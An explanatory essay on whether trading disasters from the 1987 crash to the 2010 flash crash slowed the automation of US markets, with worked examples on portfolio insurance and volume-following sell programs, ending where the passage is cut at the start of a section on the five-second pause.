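# Whether automated trading disasters from 1987 to 2012 slowed the automation of markets

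## What would count as slowing the automation of markets?

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides some or all of an order's timing, price, size and destination. Such programs spread through US stock and futures markets from the 1980s onward. Sudden losses occurred in the stock market crash of October 1987, in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, and on 1 August 2012, when the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Critics blamed trading programs each time, and exchanges and regulators introduced new controls.

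Whether the disasters slowed automation depends on what "automation" means. It can refer to the share of trading done by programs, to which decisions people hand over to them, or to how tightly firms and exchanges restrict them, and automation can increase by one of these measures while decreasing by another.

### How an order reaches the market

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity, either at the best price available or at a stated price or better. The investor gives it to a broker, a firm that trades on clients' behalf, and the broker usually passes it to an exchange, where buyers meet sellers. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, have described brokers also sending orders to alternative trading systems and to dealers outside the exchanges. People used to match buyers with sellers face to face on the floor of the New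 York Stock Exchange. Vahey and Oppenheimer explain in *The Need For Speed*, an introduction to high-speed trading, that a computer in the exchange's data centre, called the matching engine, now does this.

An investor can sell shares without waiting for another investor who wants to buy, because firms called market makers continuously offer both to buy and to sell. They earn the gap between the two prices. If a market maker bids $60.00 for a share and asks $60.01, it gains a cent on every share it buys from one customer and sells to another, provided the price does not fall while it holds the stock. Market makers supply much of a market's liquidity, which is the ease of trading promptly without moving the price. In a liquid stock, a sale of 100 shares has no visible effect on the price, but a sale of 100,000 at once may use up every offer to buy near the current price, so the remaining shares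 sell for much less.

An index future is a contract whose value follows a stock index such as the S&P 500. A pension fund can cut its exposure to the whole stock market with one futures trade, without selling any shares. The futures trade mainly in Chicago and the shares mainly in and around New York, but traders keep their prices close by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, which is called index arbitrage. A shock in one market therefore reaches the other quickly, and even more quickly when programs do the arbitrage.

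Programs work at several points along this chain. Some break up a big investor's order and feed it out slowly. Others act as market makers or run the arbitrage. In high-frequency trading (HFT), a firm uses algorithms to trade for its own account, relying on very high speed and holding positions briefly.

### Extent, scope and bounds

Extent, the simplest measure, is the share of trading that programs do, but it is easy to mismeasure. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, reported in its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) that about 91.5% of US futures volume in 2012 was electronic, but that figure includes orders that a person thought of and typed. The New York Stock Exchange's category of "program trading" can also include human decisions, because it covers any order in a basket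 of at least 15 stocks worth $1 million or more, whether or not a computer made the decision.

Scope is the list of decisions that the program makes. European law defines algorithmic trading with such a list, which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restated in *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022): whether to start the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes programs that only choose the exchange, although brokers once made that choice themselves.

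Delegated authority, meaning the trading decisions a program may make without a person approving each one, is narrower than the legal category of algorithmic trading. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) counts trading as algorithmic even where a trader must authorise every order, because a program has still set the price or the size. The trader can veto orders in such a firm, but the veto's effectiveness depends on how many orders the trader must approve in an hour, which no definition captures.

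Bounds are limits and stops on what a trading program can do, such as the largest order it may send, the range of prices it may use, and the number of messages it may send per second. A bound restrains a firm only if the people it inconveniences cannot lift it. ESMA therefore distinguishes a hard block, which stops the order and may not be overridden by a trader alone, from a soft block, which gives a warning that the trader may dismiss.

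One order shows how the three differ. Suppose a mutual fund wants to sell 100,000 shares of Coca-Cola. Vahey and Oppenheimer describe a simple program that sells an amount equal to 5% of the shares traded in each hour. If a million shares trade each hour, the program sells at most 50,000 an hour, and the fund finishes in two hours. Traders call the original order the parent order and the pieces child orders. The table compares this program with a telephone call and two more ambitious programs, using invented limits.

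| How the fund sells | What a person decides | What the program decides | Automatic limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone call to a broker | Everything | Nothing | None |
| Program sells 5% of volume | Whether to sell, how many, the 5% rule, the lowest price | Timing and size of each child order | No child order above 5,000 shares |
| Program seeks the best price before the close | Whether to sell and how many | Timing, size, pace, price and exchange | The same, plus no sale more than 2% below the last price and no more than 100,000 shares in all |
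| Program manages the whole holding | The aim and the risk limits | All of the above, and whether to sell and how many | The same, plus a daily loss limit and a switch that stops everything |

From the second row to the fourth, the program's authority grows a great deal, and the bounds tighten at every step. A program trades all 100,000 shares in each of those rows, so extent stays the same and a statistic on programs' share of trading would show no change.

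The added limits matter because the 5,000-share cap on child orders doesn't help if somebody types 1,000,000 instead of 100,000. The program then sends 200 child orders, and each one passes. ESMA expects firms to set limits on both parent and child orders for this reason. Under the 5% rule, the program may also sell its 100,000 shares in 12 minutes if a panic lifts volume to ten million shares an hour, which is probably not what the fund meant by a gradual sale.

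Scope and bounds can overlap, because a tight enough bound takes a decision away. A rule that keeps a program within 2% of the last price leaves it some choice of price, but a band of zero leaves it none. In practice, firms set limits to catch errors without affecting ordinary trading, and for those limits the distinction holds.

As the scope of automation widens, people stay involved but do different work. The CFTC described their work as shifting "upstream" to design and "downstream" to supervision. Designers decide in advance which market conditions the program might meet and what it may do in each. Operators monitor the program and must be ready to step in when conditions fall outside the design or it seems to be malfunctioning.

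### The controls and their dates

A circuit breaker is an exchange rule that pauses or restricts trading when prices move by a set amount. A pre-trade risk check automatically tests an order against price, size, credit or capital limits before it reaches the market. A kill switch immediately stops orders from a firm or system and usually cancels those outstanding. Who holds the switch is unsettled. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, noted that the CFTC's 2013 proposals allowed for the trading firm, the clearing firm that guarantees its trades, or the exchange to hold it.

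All of these are bounds. None of them strikes a decision off the program's list, though a circuit breaker suspends trading for everybody, people included. The main dates are these:

- October 1987: US share prices crash. Much of the blame falls on portfolio insurance, a rule that sells stock or index futures as prices fall and buys as they rise.
- 1988: Exchanges introduce the first market-wide circuit breakers.
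- 2005: The SEC adopts Regulation NMS, a set of rules on competition between stock markets.
- January 2010: The SEC proposes risk controls for brokers that give clients access to exchanges.
- 6 May 2010: The flash crash.
- November 2010: The SEC adopts the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers with market access to apply pre-trade risk checks.
- May 2012: The SEC approves Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks trades in a stock outside a moving price band and pauses the stock if the price stays at the edge. It also approves lower thresholds for market-wide circuit breakers.
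- 1 August 2012: Knight Capital's loss.
- April 2013: Limit Up-Limit Down begins to operate.
- September 2013: The CFTC asks for comment on further controls, kill switches among them.

### Three possible answers

The disasters may have slowed automation. A firm that had watched a program sell into a falling market or ruin a competitor had good reason to return decisions to traders or delay its next program, and clients could abandon a strategy altogether. Evidence of slowing would be a fall in the extent of automation, or at least slower growth than would otherwise have occurred. A narrower scope would also count, with traders approving orders that programs used to send alone. Tighter bounds on programs would not be enough, as the Coca-Cola order shows.

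Alternatively, the controls may have made further delegation acceptable. A fund that would never let a program choose its own prices might agree once a hard limit caps the worst result. In that case, tighter bounds would lead to wider scope and extent. Regulators had a reason to limit the programs but keep them. According to the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), algorithmic trading has improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but some types of it may worsen periods of stress.

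Risk checks take time, and the CFTC warned that firms had an incentive to trim them in order to trade faster, which it called a "race to the bottom". A rule that requires every broker to run checks removes much of the advantage of skipping them, so it could make fast trading more attractive to a cautious firm that had avoided it.

The remaining possibility is that the disasters made little difference, and that costs, speed and market rules drove the trend. The SEC largely explained the trend this way in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), published before the flash crash. Trading in stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange was mainly manual until October 2006, when the exchange began to offer fully automated access to its quotes. The SEC considered Regulation NMS an important impetus for this change. Earlier rules had stopped other markets from trading at prices worse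 than a quote on the exchange floor, even if a person had to answer that quote by hand. Regulation NMS ended this protection for manual quotes. The exchange's average time to execute a small order that could trade immediately fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009.

Trading costs fell too. Vahey and Oppenheimer cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who wrote that human market makers sometimes charged spreads of as much as 25 cents a share two decades earlier, while spreads are now often one cent. The Chicago Fed's *Market Structure, Incentives and Fragility* (2014) also attributes high-speed trading to competition, technology and regulation. It allows that the change may be seen as natural evolution, like the arrival of computers in every other major industry. But it adds that other industries offer few examples of a malfunction bringing a firm to the brink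 of bankruptcy as fast as Knight's did, which is a reason to doubt that traders would treat such an event as a normal part of progress.

The disasters need not all have had the same effect. A disaster that ended one strategy while the rest of algorithmic trading kept growing would hardly count as slowing the automation of markets.

### Why growth alone cannot settle it

Suppose programs did 40% of the trading in a market before a disaster and 55% three years later. If their share would have reached 65% without the disaster, the disaster slowed automation. If it would have reached only 50%, the disaster and the controls that followed sped automation up. If it would have reached 55% anyway, they made no difference. The observed rise is the same in all three cases, and we cannot observe what would have happened without the disaster.

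A fall in trading by programs would be nearly as ambiguous. Vahey and Oppenheimer cite an estimate by the research firm Rosenblatt Securities that high-speed trading firms' profits fell from $5 billion in 2009 to $1 billion in 2012, and they link the decline to stiffer competition. A firm that quit the business in those years may have been frightened by the flash crash, or it may just have stopped making money.

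Economists who study the effects of HFT face a similar difficulty. *What Do We Know About High-Frequency Trading?* (2013), a review of the research, notes that HFT grew sharply over a decade in which liquidity steadily improved, but warns against concluding that one caused the other. It favors studies that isolate a change in market structure that made HFT easier. A similar study of automation could compare markets or stocks that came under a control with others that did not, or that came under it later. Limit Up-Limit Down allows such a comparison because it applied first to stocks in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 and to some exchange-traded products. The comparison is imperfect because large companies' shares trade differently from small companies' shares even without the control.

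The order of events also makes it hard to tell what caused a change. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, after the flash crash of 6 May, but had proposed it in January. At a public roundtable in June, the SEC's chairman pointed out that the agency had moved against unfiltered access (clients sending orders under a broker's identity without passing the broker's checks) before the crash. Limit Up-Limit Down was approved two months before Knight's loss and took effect eight months after it, so either could have caused a change in firms' behaviour in the spring of 2013.

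Firms also adopted controls without waiting for a rule. When the CFTC asked in 2013 whether it should require more of them, the trade association FIA surveyed its members. Every trading firm that replied already used some limit on order size, and every clearing broker that replied had a kill switch or another way to stop orders. With regulation under consideration, members had an interest in looking well prepared, and those with weak controls may not have answered. Even so, the survey is a reason not to credit the rules with every control that firms had in place.

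Market-wide circuit breakers are especially hard to judge. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, found little empirical research on whether they work, and suggested this may be because they have so rarely tripped. Even a breaker that never trips can affect what a firm lets its programs do, if the firm counts on it to halt trading. Trading data will not show this effect directly, so the evidence has to come from firms' own accounts or from markets without a breaker.

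## What did portfolio insurance do in 1987, and what happened to it afterwards?

Portfolio insurance was a service that advisory firms sold to pension funds and other large shareholders in the 1980s. The client chose a floor, the lowest value it would accept for its portfolio at the end of some period. The adviser supplied a rule for selling as prices fell and buying as they rose. The rule was meant to keep the portfolio above the floor while preserving most of the gain in a rising market. After the crash of October 1987, President Reagan appointed a task force under the investment banker Nicholas Brady. Its report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) estimated that share portfolios worth between $60 billion and $90 billion were managed under such rules, and found that the total had more than quadrupled during 1987.

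With portfolio insurance, a computer model calculated how much to sell, but in many cases people decided whether to sell it. This makes it harder to class portfolio insurance as automated trading, or to tell from its later decline whether the crash slowed automation.

### Imitating a put option

A put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. A fund that owns a share and a put at $95 cannot finish with less than $95, and it still gains if the share rises. But the put costs money. In 1987, exchanges also capped an investor's holdings of options much more tightly than its holdings of futures, which discouraged insurers from using options, according to *Final Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Miller, Hawke and colleagues, 1988). The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where most index futures traded, had appointed the committee, three academics and a lawyer,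 to study the crash.

Option theory gives a way to build the same protection out of ordinary trades. For a small change in the share price, one share plus one put changes in value by the same amount as N(d1) shares, where

d1 = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

S is the share price, K the floor, r the interest rate, T the time left in years and σ the volatility (the standard deviation of the share's yearly return). N(d1) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d1. A fund that holds N(d1) shares at every moment and keeps the rest of its money in Treasury bills should end the year as well off as if it had bought the put.

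With a share price of $100, a floor of $95, one year to run, volatility of 20% and interest of 5%, ln(100/95) is 0.051 and the second term is 0.07. Their sum divided by 0.20 gives a d1 of about 0.61. N(0.61) is 0.73, so the fund holds 0.73 of a share for each insured unit. If the price moves quickly, with nearly the whole year still to run, the holding changes as follows.

| Share price | Shares held per insured unit |
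|---|---|
| $110 | 0.86 |
| $100 | 0.73 |
| $90 | 0.53 |
| $80 | 0.31 |
| $70 | 0.12 |

When the price falls from $100 to $80, the holding drops from 0.73 to 0.31, so the fund must sell 58% of its shares. It must sell more than a quarter of them during the first ten dollars of the fall. This is in line with the task force's description of the typical model, which called for stock sales of more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% decline.

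The protection costs money even though the fund buys no option. If the share falls to $90 and then returns to $100, the fund sells 0.2 of a share at $90, buys it back at $100, and loses $2. Under the theory's assumptions, such losses add up, on average, to about what the put would have cost, $3.71 in this example. The assumptions include that volatility is constant and that the fund can trade continuously without moving the price.

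The last assumption matters most in a crash, because the floor holds only if the fund can find buyers for its shares as the price falls. At the start, the fund has $72.79 in shares and $30.92 in bills. Suppose the price drops straight from $100 to $80 before the fund can sell anything. Its shares are now worth $58.23, and with the bills it has about $89.16. Even if it then sells every share at once and earns 5% on the proceeds, it ends the year with $93.73, below the promised $95.

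Most insurers sold index futures rather than the shares themselves. The seller of a future gains when the index falls, which offsets the loss on shares the fund still owns. Futures were quicker and cheaper to trade, and several large vendors were allowed to trade only futures and had no access to their clients' stock. Index arbitrage then carried the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

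### Who set the rule and who placed the orders

The client chose a floor for the portfolio's value, the adviser's model turned it into a schedule of holdings, and a person usually decided whether to trade on that schedule. The task force described one client that had followed its adviser's instructions exactly from Wednesday 14 October to Friday 16 October. Over the weekend the adviser told this client that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday, a figure the model had calculated from Friday's closing prices. The client still had to decide whether to sell.

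People also executed the trades. Floor brokers in Chicago filled the futures orders. The futures regulator's staff checked one large brokerage house and found that nearly half of customer orders took less than a minute to execute once they reached the floor. In New York, the stock exchange's Designated Order Turnaround system, or DOT, delivered orders for baskets of shares electronically to specialists, dealers who each had the sole right to make the market in a particular stock. According to the magazine Financial History (2018), a man from the firm that had devised and first marketed portfolio insurance heard about Monday's fall on his car radio at about 7 a.m. in California, and stopped at a roadside restaurant to telephone his office.

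The model's scope was wide because it set the timing and size of each sale, regardless of anyone's opinion of what the shares were worth. Its delegated authority was small wherever a person approved the sale. The client had given up its discretion in advance but could take it back by telephone.

### From 14 to 20 October 1987

The task force compiled daily figures for the portfolio insurers' sales. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, stood just above 2,500 on the Wednesday morning.

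| Date | Change in the Dow, points | Insurers' futures sales | Insurers' share sales in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 | −95 | $534 million | no figure |
| Thursday 15 | −57 | $968 million | $257 million |
| Friday 16 | −108 | $2,123 million | $566 million |
| Monday 19 | −508 | $4,037 million | $1,748 million |
| Tuesday 20 | +102 | $2,818 million | $698 million |

The decline began with two pieces of news on Wednesday morning. At 8:30 the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than traders had expected, and long-term Treasury yields soon passed 10%. Members of a House committee were also reported to be filing a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers, which had helped to drive up share prices. The Dow lost another 45 points between 12:15 and 1:15 p.m., and the task force attributed this second drop mainly to portfolio insurers selling futures.

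By Friday's close the market had fallen 10%. Under their models, insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, or 20% of the lower estimate of insured assets, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other large traders knew roughly how the models worked and could see the insurers falling behind, so they had a reason to sell first and buy back later at lower prices.

In the first half hour of trading on Monday, a few portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to just under $400 million of stock, 28% of trading by the public. From 11:40 a.m. to 2:00 p.m., insurers as a group sold about $1.3 billion in futures and $900 million in shares, and the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950. It recovered to 2,000 by 2:45 and then dropped almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter. Three insurers sold $2.8 billion in futures that day.

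Most of the share sales on Monday came from a single client. At about 10:30 a.m. it began selling stock directly as well as futures. It sold just under $1.1 billion of stock in 13 waves, ending at about 2:00 p.m. The task force did not name the seller. Financial History identifies it as the General Motors pension fund and says Wells Fargo Investment Advisors sent the orders, 2 million shares at a time. Wells Fargo was also a leading vendor of portfolio insurance. The Los Angeles Times (1987), citing unnamed sources, reported that Wells Fargo had told the Brady inquiry it sold about 14,000 index futures contracts that Monday. Wells Fargo declined to comment.

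The daily figures add up to roughly $10.5 billion in futures and $3.3 billion in shares. The task force estimated that the models required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over the same few days, so the insurers sold between a little under half and about two-thirds of what their rules prescribed.

### Who stopped selling

Some of the shortfall was involuntary, since no market could have absorbed the full amount quickly. The rest came from decisions. Commodity Futures Trading Commission staff interviewed the people who made them and reported the findings in the agency's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity During October* (1988).

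One pension fund stopped selling around noon on Monday, although its program still recommended further sales. Futures seemed to be trading far below the value of the underlying shares, and selling at those prices would have made the insurance much more expensive. The manager also could not tell what the shares were worth, because some had not opened for trading and the exchange's price reports were running late. The fund was under less pressure to sell because it had already cut its exposure to shares before that day. Over the following days, it sold when the gap between futures and share prices narrowed and held back when the gap widened.

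Another manager sold futures until he reached the limit of his hedge exemption, the exchange's permission for a hedger to hold a larger position than other traders. When he told his clients that he could sell no more that day, one large pension fund ended its insurance program. But it told him to keep selling over the next days until futures covered half of its portfolio, a target that people had chosen.

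A third fund refused to sell futures at a discount and sold some shares instead. On Monday, a small fund completed most of the sales its model required. On Tuesday it bought futures back, cutting its hedge from about 85% of the portfolio to 40%.

The rule could not stop a manager from breaking it, and these managers overrode the model when selling was most expensive, which was also when the strategy most depended on selling. A fund that stops selling halfway down bears the cost of the insurance without getting the floor. The General Motors program also stopped in mid-afternoon, and its head never talked about the decisions he made that day.

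### How much of the crash did the insurers cause?

The task force concluded that portfolio insurers played a large part in the decline. In its account, bad news started the fall and "ignited mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by the insurers and by a few mutual funds whose customers were withdrawing money. Traders who expected more of this selling sold first, which lowered prices and caused the insurers' models to require still more sales. Index arbitrage spread the pressure from futures to shares, but the task force did not treat arbitrageurs as the source of the decline. It thought conditions were worst after arbitrage broke down and neither market could draw on the other's buyers.

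The futures regulator's staff gave three main reasons for rejecting a more specific claim, which they called the cascade theory. According to this theory, portfolio insurers' sales push futures below the value of the shares, so arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares. Share prices then fall, the insurers' models require more futures sales, and the loop repeats.

Their first reason was that much of Monday morning's discount was not real. The published S&P 500 index uses each share's last price, and many large stocks had not yet opened, so the index still used their Friday prices. The staff built a substitute index from at least 50 stocks that had traded in 90% or more of the day's five-minute intervals. At 10:00 a.m. futures were 10 to 12 points below the published index but almost level with the substitute. Arbitrageurs who sold shares that morning to profit from the apparent discount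 got lower prices than they expected.

The timing of the sales is also evidence against a loop. Hedging institutions sold futures all day on Monday, but their heaviest and lightest selling did not line up with the market's falls and recoveries. The steepest drop came after 2:45 p.m., when insurers were selling less per hour than they had at midday and arbitrage had mostly stopped. Index arbitrage made up only about 6% of the New York Stock Exchange's volume that day, compared with more than 13% on the previous Wednesday.

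Prices also did not recover. If a technical loop had pushed the market too low, prices should have returned to their earlier level when the loop ended. On 26 October, after a week with very little arbitrage, the Dow closed only 55 points above its close on the day of the crash. The staff concluded that investors had changed their minds about what shares were worth.

These findings are strong evidence against the loop, but weaker evidence against blaming the insurers. The theory, as the staff defined it, requires arbitrage to carry the selling to New York, but on Monday the insurers also sold shares there directly. In the staff's survey, these direct sales came to 39.9 million shares, slightly more than the 37.5 million that arbitrageurs sold. Comparing sales with prices half an hour at a time would also miss the effect of traders selling because they expected the insurers to sell later. The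 failure of prices to recover is evidence about how far they should eventually have fallen, but the task force was mainly explaining why they fell so fast.

The two reports also differ on the insurers' share of Monday's futures trading, mainly because they used different totals. The task force put the insurers' sales at over 40% and the regulator's staff put them at 20%, although their counts of contracts were similar, at 34,500 and 32,700. The task force excluded exchange members' trades for their own accounts from the total, while the staff used the whole market's volume, about 162,000 contracts. By the staff's method, the task force's count comes to 21%.

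The regulator's earlier estimate, 12% to 24%, was reported in two ways. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, a summary of the regulator's data, gives it as a share of short-side volume, meaning contracts sold. *CFTC Study Fails to Link Index Arbitrage to Crash*, a report in the Los Angeles Times, gives it as a share of total volume. These are the same if each contract is counted once, because every contract traded has exactly one seller. The final report's 20% is within that range, but it includes other institutional hedging, so portfolio insurance alone accounts for somewhat less.

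On Tuesday, futures fell 27% between 10:00 a.m. and 12:15 p.m., with insurers among the heaviest sellers. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange then suspended trading, so most insurers could no longer sell. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures trading resumed. The task force took this as a sign that the insurers' selling, and the sight of very cheap futures, had been pushing share prices down.

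Miller and colleagues credited Tuesday afternoon's recovery to companies' announcements that they would buy back their own shares and to the Federal Reserve's promise to support the banks. Both explanations may be partly right, since the task force also thought the buybacks turned the market around from about 2:00 p.m. One suspension of less than an hour, on a day full of other news, is not enough evidence to tell how much each contributed.

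The Chicago committee also defended portfolio insurance on broader grounds. It estimated that other investors' selling in New York was three to five times as large as the insurers', and pointed out that markets abroad fell as far without portfolio insurance. A statistical study by the exchange's staff found no reliable relation between price changes over 15 minutes and trading by pension funds or broker-dealers in the same interval. The exchange had a strong interest in clearing its own product, so the committee's conclusions warrant more caution than its data. The foreign comparison has some force, because London was already down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened. However, some of the selling in London came from American mutual funds trying to get ahead of the rush.

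The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) came closer to the task force's view. According to Miller and colleagues, the SEC's *The October 1987 Market Break* (1988) found that portfolio insurance and arbitrage together made up no more than 20% of trading in S&P 500 stocks on Monday as a whole, but more than 60% in three ten-minute periods between 1:00 and 2:00 p.m. The committee objected that in a short enough interval the share of any active seller approaches 100%. This is a fair warning against picking intervals, but ten minutes is long enough for thousands of trades. Still, according to the Los Angeles Times article *SEC Study Says Market Has Become Even More Volatile Since the Crash*, the staff could not say precisely what had caused the fall, and thought one basic factor was a realisation that shares were overpriced.

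Portfolio insurance may also have helped push prices up before the crash. The task force thought that pension funds with insurance typically took more risk by buying more shares, because they expected to get out quickly if the market fell. Miller's committee doubted that this had mattered much. It calculated that even if insured funds had moved $30 billion into shares in 1987, they would have accounted for about 5% of the $600 billion rise in the market between January and August.

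Most of the selling in the 1987 crash came from investors who did not use portfolio insurance, and investors had reasons to sell that had nothing to do with the models. But a few institutions following similar rules were selling billions of dollars of stock and futures without much regard to price, and other traders knew it, which probably made the fall faster and deeper. Cheap futures trading had encouraged each insurer to believe it could sell whenever it needed to, which proved false when they all tried at once.

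### The decline of portfolio insurance

Clients began leaving almost immediately. By the spring of 1988 the amount of portfolio insurance in force had "by all accounts, been dropping steadily and substantially", Miller and colleagues wrote, though they gave no figure. Vendors had also loosened the programs to give managers more choice about how to respond when futures appeared much cheaper than shares. The committee cited an early 1988 article on the subject by Hayne Leland, who co-invented portfolio insurance and co-founded its leading vendor, Leland O'Brien Rubinstein. The committee judged the strategy's problems, if there had been any, "largely self-correcting".

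The worked example shows why a client might have lost faith in portfolio insurance. When the market falls by a fifth or more in a day, a fund cannot trade at the prices the formula assumes, so it may end below its floor even if it follows the formula exactly. Funds that departed from the formula could no longer rely on it to keep them above the floor.

Cost was a second reason, and the one managers gave in the regulator's interviews. On Monday afternoon futures fell as much as 20 points below an index that closed at about 225, so an insurer that sold then received almost 9% less than the quoted value of the shares it was protecting. This discount was real, unlike the morning's, because it also appeared in the regulator's substitute index. In the theory behind portfolio insurance, the cost depends on volatility, which the vendor had to estimate in advance, and the crash showed how wrong that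 estimate could be.

Blame probably contributed to the decline of portfolio insurance, but its effect is harder to establish. The day after the crash, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported strong signs that computerised insurance programs had set off the waves of selling. Calls to restrict the strategy followed, and revived when the Brady and SEC reports appeared. According to Miller's committee, the calls then largely died away because so much of the insurance had gone. No regulator had banned it. Funds that gave up insurance in those months had lost money on it and read criticism of it at about the same time, so the two motives are difficult to separate.

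Selling as prices fall continued after portfolio insurance declined. A dealer who sells a put to a fund loses money if the market drops, and can hedge by selling futures on the way down. The task force saw options traders doing this on Friday 16 October and compared their behaviour to the insurers'. As funds bought puts instead of imitating them with portfolio insurance, more of this selling passed to dealers. Traded options might still have been safer, as Miller's committee noted, because their prices and volumes would have shown everyone how much protection investors wanted. Only people who could guess at the insurers' models could anticipate their sales.

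Later investment products can follow similar rules without option theory. Constant-proportion insurance holds shares equal to a fixed multiple of the gap between the portfolio's value and its floor. With $100 of assets, a floor of $80 and a multiple of three, the fund holds $60 of shares. After a 10% fall in share prices, the fund has $94 and its target drops to $42, so it must sell $12 of its remaining $54 of shares. A volatility-target fund sells when markets become more turbulent, which usually happens as prices fall.

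A leveraged fund that promises twice the market's daily return also has to sell after the market falls. If it has $100 of assets and $200 of exposure, a 10% fall leaves it with $80 and $180, and it must sell $20 of exposure to get back to twice its assets. The amounts sold and the people who bear the loss differ from those in portfolio insurance, but a formula sets the size of the sale in both. A modern fund can send these orders to the market without the telephone calls that gave managers in 1987 a chance to refuse.

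### A retreat from what?

The decline of portfolio insurance was a retreat from one flawed strategy and, to a small extent, from automation. The surviving programs were loosened so that managers could wait to sell when futures were cheap, a timing decision the rule used to make. This reduced the scope of automation, but it gave managers less new authority than it seems to, because they had already been making that decision during the crash.

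Automated trading in general did not decline with portfolio insurance. The New York Stock Exchange asked its members on 20 October to stop using its electronic order system for program trading, and lifted the last of these restrictions on 9 November. Within two months program trading was prominent again. The SEC found that it was a major force in a 140-point fall in the Dow in January 1988, according to *SEC Blames Program Trades for ’88 Dive* (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Critics then turned from portfolio insurance to index arbitrage, which several Wall Street firms temporarily gave up in 1989. The exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, but both strategies remained legal.

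The funds probably would not have behaved very differently without the models, either. Managers told the regulator's staff that they would have sold shares if they had been unable to hedge with futures, and one who had hedged said he would otherwise have had to sell during the plunge. These managers had an interest in presenting futures as harmless, but pension funds had sold in falling markets long before there was a formula for it. With the formula, many funds sold on the same predictable schedule, which other traders knew. Clients abandoned that schedule after 1987. They had much less reason to abandon the electronic order systems, which had struggled with the volume but played no part in the decisions to sell.

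## What did trading programs do in the 2010 flash crash?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% within a few minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow was almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which the staffs of two regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published that autumn. According to the report, one institution's program did damage by selling index futures without any limit on price, and many other firms' programs then added to it by stopping trading in shares.

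### A sale of 75,000 futures

The Greek debt crisis had unsettled markets that day, and by 2:30 p.m. New York time the Dow was down about 2.5%. In the E-mini, an S&P 500 future that trades only electronically, the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. One E-mini contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon.

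At 2:32 a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. The regulators did not name the seller, but it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed Financial, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, in the futures trade publication FOW. The group could have asked a dealer to take on the whole sale, or had traders enter the orders by hand. Instead it used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The program in the Coca-Cola example also sold a fixed share of volume, 5%, but this one had no minimum price.

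The same group had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, combining manual trading with several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

A target of 9% of volume may have looked cautious. On the three previous days, an average of about 2.4 million contracts traded in each 405-minute session, or roughly 5,900 a minute. At 9% of that pace, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and finished in 2 hours and 20 minutes. Volume on 6 May was far higher, so the program sold much faster. The table is based on the regulators' reconstruction.

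| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000. The E-mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of volume, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The E-mini falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's system pauses trading in the E-mini. Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level. |
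| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon begins to rise. |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Prices collapse in several hundred individual shares and funds. |
| About 2:51 | The program sells the last of its 75,000 contracts. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the drop. |

### How volume fed on itself

The program treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But volume also rises when the same contracts pass repeatedly between firms that don't want to keep them. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect.

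Suppose other traders exchange 1,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. It starts by selling 90 contracts, which fast firms buy. If those firms then resell each contract among themselves ten times within the minute, the first sale and the resales add 990 to volume, and the program's target for the next minute rises to 9% of 1,990, or about 179. The table compares this with a market in which the firms resell each contract only twice.

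| Minute | Program's sales, two resales | Program's sales, ten resales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 114 | 179 |
| 3 | 121 | 267 |
| 4 | 123 | 355 |
| 5 | 123 | 441 |

If each contract the program sells is resold k times, it adds 1 + k contracts to volume, and the program sells 9% of that amount as extra contracts in the next minute. If 0.09 × (1 + k) is below one, the selling rate eventually levels off. If it is above one, which takes more than about ten resales, the selling rate grows until the order is finished or somebody stops the program. In the right-hand column, the program's sales almost quintuple in five minutes although no new investor has arrived to buy.

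By the time of the pause, the real program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, five times what it would have sold at the previous days' average pace. It is unclear how much of this was due to resales. High-frequency traders accounted for a smaller share of volume on 6 May as a whole than on the three days before, so most of the extra volume came from other traders. The design was flawed either way, because the program sold faster when volume rose for any reason, including panic.

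### The five-second pause

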